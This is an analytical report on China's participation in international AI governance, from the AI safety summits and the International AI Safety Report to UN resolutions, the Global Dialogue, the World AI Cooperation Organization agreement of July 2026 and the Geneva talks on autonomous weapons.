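Bletchley's most durable result is a scientific report. All the countries present welcomed a British plan to review the evidence on frontier AI, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. The project became the International AI Safety Report, with a panel of government nominees to advise the chair.

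China took up its place on the panel. The membership notice for the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, lists China's nominee as Yi Zeng, the professor who had warned the Security Council about human extinction. Panel members advise on the content and are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. Brazil, Chile and India also chose academics, while France named a government AI coordinator and the United States a Commerce Department lawyer.

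For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a panel member. China remained among these countries. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. The report found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers already use AI in cyber operations. The United States commented on drafts but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed.

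China therefore has the steadier record on this part of the follow-up, but its commitment is modest. The panel gives technical feedback and endorses no policy, so a government can nominate a member without accepting any of the report's findings. Still, the report gives Chinese scientists a regular say in how an international group describes the risks, and it has had some coverage in the Chinese press. In China Daily, Xu (2026) reported on a Washington seminar about the 2026 edition and listed China among the countries that had nominated or supported its experts.

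### A network of institutes without China

China does not take part in the network that leaders proposed in Seoul, which began work in 2024. Under the Statement of Intent, the network's members might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and create tests together. These activities are closer to practical oversight than anything in the declarations China signed.

The leaders had planned the network "among key partners", but Kenya, which was not one of the countries behind the Statement of Intent, has since joined. China's exclusion is therefore probably at least partly political. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the American think tank IAPS, warns that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to admit the Chinese government, even though China is important in frontier AI and appears willing to take part in international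 governance. There was also a practical obstacle at first, because China did not present any body as its equivalent of an AI safety institute until the China AI Safety and Development Association was launched alongside the Paris summit.

The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, said the institute planned to use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement.

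When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, China was still not among its ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The members had just finished their first guide to good practice for independent evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, links to the guide, so Chinese evaluators can read it. But they have no say in writing it and no access to whatever members share only with each other.

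### Were the signatures worth anything?

China arguably gave up nothing by attending the summits and signing their declarations, since no summit text required it to change a law, test a model or admit an inspector. It signed the broad declarations but none of the texts on outside evaluation. Singer and colleagues, who draw on dozens of interviews, think the Chinese government probably backed the country's new safety association mainly to take part in global discussions. As of June 2025, they had not seen this engagement lead to substantive domestic policy on AI safety, particularly rigorous evaluation of Chinese frontier models.

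But other countries also sign texts that require little. The United States and the UK both endorsed the New Delhi text, which committed them to almost nothing. And signing at Bletchley did have some consequence for Beijing, because it accepted a description of catastrophic risk that other governments can quote back to it. MIRI already cites the Bletchley Declaration as a sign that China is willing to cooperate.

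The more hopeful view is that the summits brought Chinese officials and scientists to a shared understanding of the risks, and there is some evidence of this for the scientists. Singer and colleagues find that senior Chinese figures, by attending Bletchley and signing a public statement about extinction risk, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. Advisers who already worried about catastrophe could now point to a process that their own government had joined.

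Chinese concern about AI risks predated the summits. In March 2023, Yi Zeng signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and that May he signed the extinction statement. Zhang Jun also gave his "stop button" speech at the Security Council before Bletchley.

The evidence for a shared account is weaker among officials. China's later proposals to other countries did not move closer to the Bletchley Declaration, as would be expected if the summits had changed how officials described frontier risk. The 2025 Action Plan was weaker on human control than the Initiative and still did not mention biological weapons. The domestic safety framework from the standards committee TC260 is much closer to the Declaration on loss of control, but industry reports may have influenced it more than diplomacy did.

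Senior Chinese leaders talk about the dangers of AI. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "reckless competition" among countries could bring on a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. But he wanted countries to discuss the rules within the UN framework, not at the summits. So far the summits seem to have raised the standing of Chinese experts more than they have expanded the government's commitments.

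By mid-2026 the summits were also only one of several venues for international talks on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, describes about six weeks in which the Group of Seven included AI executives in its leaders' meeting in France, the UN convened its 193 member states in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and China prepared to host its own conference in Shanghai. China is not a member of the Group of Seven, but it has a vote at the UN and long experience of shaping texts there.

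## United Nations resolutions, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Chinese diplomats regularly say the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI. The ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, used the phrase at an energy forum in April 2026, according to China Daily's *Envoy* (2026). His colleague in Geneva, Jia Guide, repeated it in July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting.

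China has good reasons to prefer this venue. Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, so the Group of Seven has little weight there by numbers alone. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, often issues joint statements with China.

UN procedure also fits China's emphasis on sovereignty. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). In Geneva, Jia described digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). He probably meant American pressure on other governments to avoid Chinese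 technology, though the ministry's summary does not identify who is applying the coercion.

A forum of governments also suits China's interest in capacity-building, or helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use AI. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to a UN release in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

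### What a resolution can and cannot do

The General Assembly cannot legislate for states, beyond setting their share of the UN budget, but it can direct the UN itself. When it sets up a body, calls a meeting or requests a report, UN officials have to act. Resolutions usually reflect this difference in their verbs, as when the Assembly "establishes" a panel but "encourages" governments.

Adoption without a vote does not make a resolution any more binding. It means only that no state insisted on a vote.

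### Two resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, led by the United States, in March 2024. In July it adopted a second, led by China, on capacity-building.

| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Backers | More than 120 states | More than 140 states |
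| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development | Capacity-building in developing countries |
| Testing before release | Encouraged | No clause |
| Reporting of AI incidents | Encouraged | No clause |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Legal duty on states | None | None |

UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* gives the number of backers for the American text, and China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) gives the number for the Chinese one. China was not among the 55 states that sponsored the American draft when it first circulated, but the list was still open, so this does not show that China declined to sponsor it.

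The US-led resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is the more precise text on safety. It encourages states to promote testing and risk assessment before AI systems are used, and to let users and outsiders report faults, misuse and incidents afterwards. These provisions apply only "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. The resolution's most demanding clause calls on all states to "refrain from or cease" using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. In principle that could rule out some forms of surveillance, but each government decides for itself which systems the clause covers.

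The Chinese text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), begins with the same promise as the American one, to bridge digital divides "between and within countries". It encourages developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. China calls itself a developing country, so it can use the phrase "in a position to do so" to present its aid as a contribution rather than an obligation.

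Another clause calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. This echoes a Chinese complaint from the previous year. The South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'* reported that Ambassador Zhang Jun had told the Security Council that "a certain country" was holding back other countries' technological development. The clause does not define discrimination or mention export controls, so the United States could let it pass without changing its restrictions on chips.

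Of the Chinese resolution's 15 numbered paragraphs, six begin with "Calls upon" and five with "Encourages". Only one sets a task with a deadline, and that task is for the Secretary-General, who was to report to the Assembly two sessions later on the difficulties of developing countries. The resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in development cooperation, although China wants the UN to have that role in AI governance too.

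Both resolutions leave out military AI. States have voted on separate Assembly resolutions covering autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear command and other military AI.

### What China has delivered on capacity-building

In 2024 China planned to hold ten AI training and seminar projects for developing countries by the end of 2025, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. This promise was better than most in Chinese texts on AI because it gave a number that anyone could check. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote of "multiple" training programmes in its account a year after the plan's release.

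China and Zambia co-chair the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of UN members. Over two years the group held four open meetings and three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives of member states, according to *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI*, a page from China's intellectual property office (CNIPA). In Geneva in July 2026, representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed the framework of a new capacity-building network, which a centre at Fudan University helped to set up (Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026)).

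All these figures come from Chinese officials or government websites, and neither 2024 resolution provides for an independent count. The figures measure activity rather than results, so they suggest that China has done something but don't show whether a regulator in Zambia is now better able to judge an AI system. Song Haitao, the head of a Shanghai AI institute, told the Geneva Dialogue that China was systematically advancing capacity-building through the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Song sits on the UN's scientific panel in a personal capacity, but he is not an outside auditor of Chinese aid. In its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments with financing and "measurable progress".

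### The panel and the Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, settled the details and set up both on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can come from any country, so China and the United States can have only two each, regardless of how much of the research their scientists do. The panel reviews existing studies and publishes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore warn that a safeguard does not work, but it cannot tell a government to adopt another. Its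 co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and involves companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Its agenda includes safe and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open models. Two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. These will inform a review of the Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

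The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue both rank low on the three scales used for judging commitments: obligation, precision and delegation. Neither can create an obligation, and the Dialogue's agenda is too broad to be precise. The panel involves modest delegation, because its scientists may interpret evidence for governments, but they do not monitor any government's conduct.

The drafts of the resolution give only limited evidence of what China sought, but they show the ban on military topics becoming stricter. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Compact. The third draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, in words almost identical to those of China's 2024 resolution. By the fourth draft, the limit also covered all the work of the panel and the Dialogue, and this did not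 change afterwards.

This result is consistent with China's preferences, but the drafts do not show who asked for the changes. More than 140 states had backed the similarly worded 2024 resolution, and the American resolution also excluded military AI. China's stated aims are equal decision-making, help for developing countries and respect for sovereignty. The final text gives every government a place in the Dialogue and makes closing digital divides one of its purposes. But the Dialogue makes no binding decisions, so equal decision-making there means only that every government can join the discussion.

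### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. None of the AI summits had nearly as wide a range of governments.

It produced a summary but no agreement between states. In the version from the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs report four areas of "emerging convergence":

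- AI has great promise, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring people together.

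China, like most governments, could agree with nearly all of this without changing any policy. The list does not mention loss of control, biological weapons or tests for frontier models, although Secretary-General António Guterres had raised common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them, according to a speaker in a United Nations transcript of the second day. In CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked for the summary to include red lines, with prohibitions on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

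The third point also makes agreement sound wider than it was. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three international lawyers on EJIL: Talk!, compared the participants' written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did the statements of Türkiye and Japan. Omitting these terms does not necessarily mean rejecting them, and one country rarely controls a bloc's statement. Still, the 2024 resolution that China itself put forward refers to human rights repeatedly.

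The lawyers found more common ground on access to technology, and they think the Dialogue could deliver commitments there. Jia's remarks fit that view. According to the ministry's summary, he spoke about inclusion, capacity-building and the coming conference in Shanghai.

### China in the Security Council

The Security Council, unlike the Assembly, can take decisions that bind every UN member. In 2004 it used this power to require all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. China, like the other four permanent members, could veto a similar decision on AI.

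So far the Security Council has only discussed AI. At its first meeting on the subject, in July 2023, China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse" (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). At an open debate on 24 September 2025, some governments asked the Council to do more. Greece's prime minister compared the task with dealing with nuclear weapons, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted the Council to promote human control over military AI (WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*). Ma Zhaoxu made his case for sovereign equality the next day, at a separate UN meeting to launch the Global Dialogue.

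France called the next high-level meeting for 23 September 2026 and invited the heads of several AI companies. By then the requests were more specific. Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and a common way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems to verify compliance (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

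China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He said countries should "attach equal importance to development and security", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His call for emergency response comes close to Bengio's request for incident reporting. But in the remarks news agencies reported, Fu did not take up the proposed ban or offer to let anyone verify Chinese models.

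The United States openly opposed global regulation of AI. President Donald Trump had told the Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and his adviser Michael Kratsios said that the Council should share best practices rather than regulate AI globally. Britain and France wanted governments to do more, and the French foreign minister called for an international framework, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's stated position was closer to France's, but there was no vote on a text that would have tested the difference.

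### A way to wait, or the only universal forum?

China's call for UN-led rules can be read as a way of delaying them. The timetable supports this reading, since the Compact's review comes three years after the Compact itself, and the most that governments have to agree on by then is a set of common understandings with no legal force. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A government that expects no agreement can call for UN rules with little risk of having to obey any.

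The opposite reading is that only the UN could make rules for everyone. The Council of Europe's AI convention is open mainly to its own members and invited states, and the AI summits have no permanent membership. Binding rules that leave out either China or the United States would leave out much of the world's frontier AI. The UN can also produce binding law on technology without unanimity at the start. In December 2019 the Assembly voted, with China's support and over American opposition, to start work on a cybercrime treaty, which it adopted in December 2024. The treaty took five years and binds only the states that ratify it.

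Countries need not wait for universal agreement, however. Baerbock herself argued that groups of countries could act on child safety before all 193 agreed, as coalitions have done on climate change (Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). If China opposed such early agreements because they bypassed the UN, the charge of delay would be much stronger. At the summits, China signed several declarations outside the UN but not the ones on testing, so its record is mixed.

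A better test of China's support for UN rules is whether it proposes any in the General Assembly, the forum it prefers. The cybercrime treaty shows that it knows how to support a negotiation there. On civilian AI, it has sponsored a resolution on capacity-building but has not proposed that the Assembly start work on a safety treaty. American opposition makes such a proposal unlikely to succeed, which is a fair reason not to hurry. It also means that China risks very little by supporting UN rules in general terms. On balance, the evidence suggests that China's position delays rules, whether or not that is its purpose.

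China has moved faster outside the UN system, where its World AI Cooperation Organization went from proposal to signed agreement in about a year. The foreign ministry has said it hopes the organisation and the Global Dialogue will reinforce each other.

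## The World AI Cooperation Organization agreement of July 2026

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's clearest step beyond political commitments on AI. China proposed the organisation in July 2025, signed its founding agreement with 28 other states in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and ratified it less than four months later. The agreement will legally bind its parties once it enters into force. As far as the official summaries show, it commits them to an organisation but does not require them to test or restrict AI systems, or to report or disclose anything about them.

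### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. China had not yet released details of a charter.

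Xi Jinping took the proposal to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in November 2025, according to Fudan University. In February 2026 President Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi, according to the Russian news agency Interfax (2026). On 17 June Chinese officials told a press conference that they were speeding up preparations. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as a response to developing countries that wanted help closing the digital divide. No government had formally announced that it would join before the day of the signing, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

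A year is quick for an intergovernmental agreement. The Council of Europe took four years to get from its feasibility study to a convention open for signature. China's diplomatic effort no doubt helped, and the content probably did too, because governments can agree on a council and an office much faster than on changes to their own laws.

### Who has joined, and who is bound

Twenty-nine states, including China, signed the agreement on 16 July, and eight more signed two weeks later. The table uses the list from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, rearranged, with Russia moved from Asia to Europe.

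| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
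| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC writes that the later eight "acceded", which in treaty law means consenting to be bound in a single step. But Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that their ministers and diplomats signed the agreement, as the first 29 had done. If the eight still have to ratify it, they were no more bound in August than the first 29. By 9 November China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 founding members, though its spokesman did not name the new one.

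"Founding member" is a political title for now, because most of these states have only signed the agreement. China was the first to ratify it, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved it on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Russia followed on 18 November, when its government formally accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the state news service Vesti (2026). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification.

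It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, gives 26 November both as the date the agreement takes effect and as the date of the Russian decree accepting it. The date more likely belongs to the decree, since it would be unusual for an agreement with 38 signatories to take effect after two ratifications.

The list of 37 members includes no Group of Seven country and no EU member state. India, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also missing. Apart from China, WAICO therefore lacks the countries where companies build the most capable models. Thailand is not on the list either, although its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but China itself accounts for a large share of both.

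Some governments have joined both this organisation and Western-led efforts. Kenya belongs to WAICO and to the international network of AI testing institutes, and Indonesia signed both the WAICO agreement and the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks. China Central Television (2026), citing unnamed officials, stressed that joining does not affect a member's cooperation with third parties.

### What the agreement asks of a member

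Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement's text, according to Klerk.ru, and SESEC links to a copy on Digital Watch, a site that tracks digital policy. The governments' summaries mostly cover aims and functions and omit several clauses that normally determine how much a treaty requires. The table combines these summaries with SESEC's account of the organs.

| Subject | What the summaries report | Duty concerning AI systems |
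|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Cooperation, global governance, and AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" | None reported |
| Functions | More consistent technical standards, interoperability, support for open source | None reported |
| Organs | A Council that decides and a Secretariat that carries out its decisions; the Council can create working groups | None reported |
| Decisions | The agreement sets a procedure; no details of voting or of whether decisions bind members | Would depend on their legal force |
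| Membership | Open to any state; the Council may admit other states and organisations as observers | None reported |
| Funding | No details | None reported |
| Entry into force, withdrawal, disputes | No details | None reported |

The wording on purposes comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and the list of functions comes from the Russian government, as reported by Interfax. One function sounds stronger in English translation. In Interfax's Russian, the organisation is to raise the level of consistency among technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a body that coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states, translates this as "harmonizing technical standards". Harmonising usually suggests that everyone adopts a common standard, whereas states can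 make their standards more consistent and still keep their own.

The function on technical standards is the closest to a safety rule on testing. A standard could set out how to examine a model for dangerous abilities, but the summaries do not specify this. A standard is also binding only when a government or a contract requires its use.

China Central Television describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says membership will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room in principle for necessary constraints. But officials were recruiting members at the time, and the assurance was clearly meant to show that joining would restrict them little.

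The summaries mention no duty to disclose either. Members will exchange policies and share good practice, but each can presumably choose what to share. A government could tell its partners nothing about its most advanced models, or about an accident involving one, without breaking any rule described in the summaries.

A summary can leave out a minor duty, such as a periodic report to the Council. Beijing and Moscow are much less likely to have both left out a duty to test or restrict AI systems, since that would have been the most newsworthy clause in the agreement. Members most likely agree to take part in an organisation and possibly to help pay for it.

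China's ratification suggests, though only weakly, that the WAICO agreement has no clause letting another party take China to the International Court of Justice. China normally opts out of such clauses when it ratifies a treaty, as it did with the UN Convention against Corruption in 2005. The Standing Committee's one-sentence decision to ratify the WAICO agreement contains no reservation.

On the three scales, WAICO therefore looks very different from the Council of Europe's AI convention, although obligation is high for both once they are in force. The convention requires governments, in loose terms, to adopt measures on the use of AI, while WAICO's known duties are about running an institution. Its rules on organs may be quite precise, but they don't cover how to handle a dangerous model. WAICO delegates little so far, because its Council consists of member states and the summaries mention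 no outside body with the power to judge a member's conduct.

The network of testing institutes is the reverse case: it rests only on political statements but does more practical work on safety.

### A separate body that supports the UN

WAICO is an independent organisation outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO prestige but no UN status. Independent organisations such as the World Health Organization joined the UN system through formal agreements with the UN. For WAICO, China Central Television mentions only plans to "explore" cooperation with the UN and regional bodies.

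Guterres welcomed the project in Shanghai, calling it a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative and adding that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (*First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, from Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC). According to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global, he also wanted countries to recognise each other's standards on model testing, risk identification and liability, with a basis in international law, which is more than the known terms of the agreement provide.

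Beijing insists that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, yet its most concrete achievement, WAICO, is outside the UN. Beijing says WAICO will support the UN, in particular by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact. WAICO is compatible with Beijing's position on the UN as long as it sticks to training people and sharing technology. The two would be harder to reconcile if WAICO began writing rules that its members then brought to the UN already agreed.

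WAICO also makes it hard for China to object if a different group of countries makes rules on AI before all 193 UN members agree, because China has itself set up an organisation with 37 other willing states.

### Whose standards, and whose seat?

Critics of WAICO mainly worry about China's influence. The Strategist calls the 29 signatures "an impressive achievement for China" but urges democracies to act before Beijing can write the world's rules for AI. SESEC sees a resemblance to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

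WAICO could influence standards without compelling governments to follow them. If a working group drafted a guideline on how a ministry should check an AI system before buying it, governments with few AI engineers might adopt it because writing their own would be expensive. Their tenders would then refer to the guideline, which would give an advantage to suppliers that already met it. Those suppliers would probably include Chinese companies, especially if Chinese experts had written the first draft.

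This has not happened yet, but at least one member openly expects commercial gains. Russia's deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko said taking part would help promote Russian technology and expertise in foreign markets, according to Interfax.

The second criticism, that development comes before safety, has better evidence. China Central Television lists three priorities for the organisation: building capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges; matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it; and supporting the UN. Safety is among the organisation's aims but not among these priorities. In July 2025 Ma had said that the organisation would start with technical and ethical guidelines, so training and supply have moved ahead of guidelines within a year.

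Beijing may prefer to talk about development, but it didn't have to force the subject on other members, who seem content to put it first. Caixin Global reports that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office. Governments had also ranked capacity-building first in the UN's consultation before the Geneva Dialogue.

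China's main offer at the launch was also about development. In his speech of 17 July, Xi promised developing countries the 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system called Mazu, which would go to 30 countries. These promises are not terms of the agreement and, as reported, do not depend on joining WAICO. They are still easier to check than most Chinese commitments on AI, because someone can count the trainees in 2031. WAICO could help by publishing the numbers each year.

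Chinese scholars and commentators mostly defend the organisation as a way to give developing countries more representation. *From Shanghai to the World* (CISS, 2026), a podcast from an international security centre at Tsinghua University, describes WAICO as strengthening their "representation and voice". The state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) argues that these countries are badly under-represented and that AI governance is fragmented while the technology advances rapidly.

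The complaint is fair about some institutions and less so about others. Kenya is the only African member of the testing network, and the leaders' group in Seoul consisted of ten countries and the EU. But Togo has the same vote as China or the United States in the UN General Assembly. WAICO gives Togo a place in an organisation devoted to AI, but the value of that place depends on the voting rule, who funds the organisation and who runs the Secretariat. SESEC reported after the signing that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

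The organization can also increase small countries' representation and China's influence at the same time. A small country may gain its first regular say on AI standards in a body whose host, China, supplies the building, the trainers and most of the technical expertise. Observers will be better able to judge how much influence such a country has when a member first opposes a draft that China supports.

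### What a first safety rule would need

WAICO has no rules yet. On 9 November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still talking about bringing the organisation into operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

An organisation can begin without safety duties and acquire them later. The founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not open every member's nuclear facilities to inspection. Most states accepted comprehensive inspections under separate agreements, as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of its members without nuclear weapons. The apparent lack of safety duties in WAICO's agreement therefore does not rule out serious rules, but members would have to consent to those rules separately unless the agreement already lets the Council bind members.

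A guideline would count as a safety obligation only if a member could break it and others could find out. It would have to specify who must act, which systems and dangers it covers, what happens when a model fails a test, and who receives and may check the results. The 2023 Initiative's proposal on risk testing left these questions open.

For example, a rule might require each member to make developers test whether models above a certain threshold can help with biological weapons, keep any model that fails off the market, and send the results to the Secretariat within 30 days. A guideline as loose as the Shanghai Declaration would not qualify. WAICO could also adopt a partial obligation like the one in the 1944 convention on civil aviation, which requires a state that does not follow an international safety standard to notify the other members through the International Civil Aviation Organization.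 Governments could then depart from a WAICO standard but would have to disclose how they had done so.

Among the 37 known members, a rule on testing frontier models would apply mainly to China. Russia also has large language models, as Grigorenko pointed out, but most of the others use systems that foreign companies build. For them, a duty to report accidents or to check a system before a hospital or power company installs it would matter more. The testing rule would not cover American developers, and China might resist limits that its main competitor does not share. But China could at least propose that members tell each other which tests their developers have run. It would not have to wait for the United States, since sharing this information need not slow the development of any model.

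## Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

The UN's new AI bodies are not allowed to deal with military matters, so governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action, though states disagree on the exact definition. China has supported a binding agreement on them in principle since 2016. At a CCW conference in November 2026, most of the states pressing for action wanted to start treaty negotiations, but the conference settled for a weaker process after Russia and the United States resisted.

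### How the Convention works

The CCW dates from 1980. The main treaty is mostly procedural, and its five protocols contain the limits on weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the parties that accept it. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a meeting of the parties that November, describes China as a party to the Convention and all five protocols. China has therefore accepted binding limits on weapons in this forum before.

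The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that this tends to limit any deal to weak terms that every party can accept.

A serious argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks, since a ban without them would mostly restrain countries that do not make the weapons. Governments that lost patience with consensus negotiated treaties elsewhere against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but China, Russia and the United States have not joined either treaty.

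A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work on autonomous weapons. Despite its name, it consists mainly of government delegations, and it can only make recommendations. The parties decide what to do with them at an annual meeting or a review conference, which is held about every five years. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an "instrument" without prejudging its nature. An instrument can be any agreed text, so both supporters and opponents of a treaty could accept this mandate.

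### China's papers from 2016 to 2022

In a paper for the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, China supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, similar to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. This position was bolder than that of most military powers. However, the laser protocol bans only the use and transfer of these lasers, so states are still free to develop them.

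In April 2018, China's delegates told the expert group that they wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. There are practical reasons for leaving out development. Much of the software that lets a drone navigate or recognise a vehicle also has civilian uses, and inspectors would struggle to tell a forbidden research project from a permitted one. But under a ban on use alone, an army could build and stockpile the weapons, and only its own restraint would keep it from using them once a war began.

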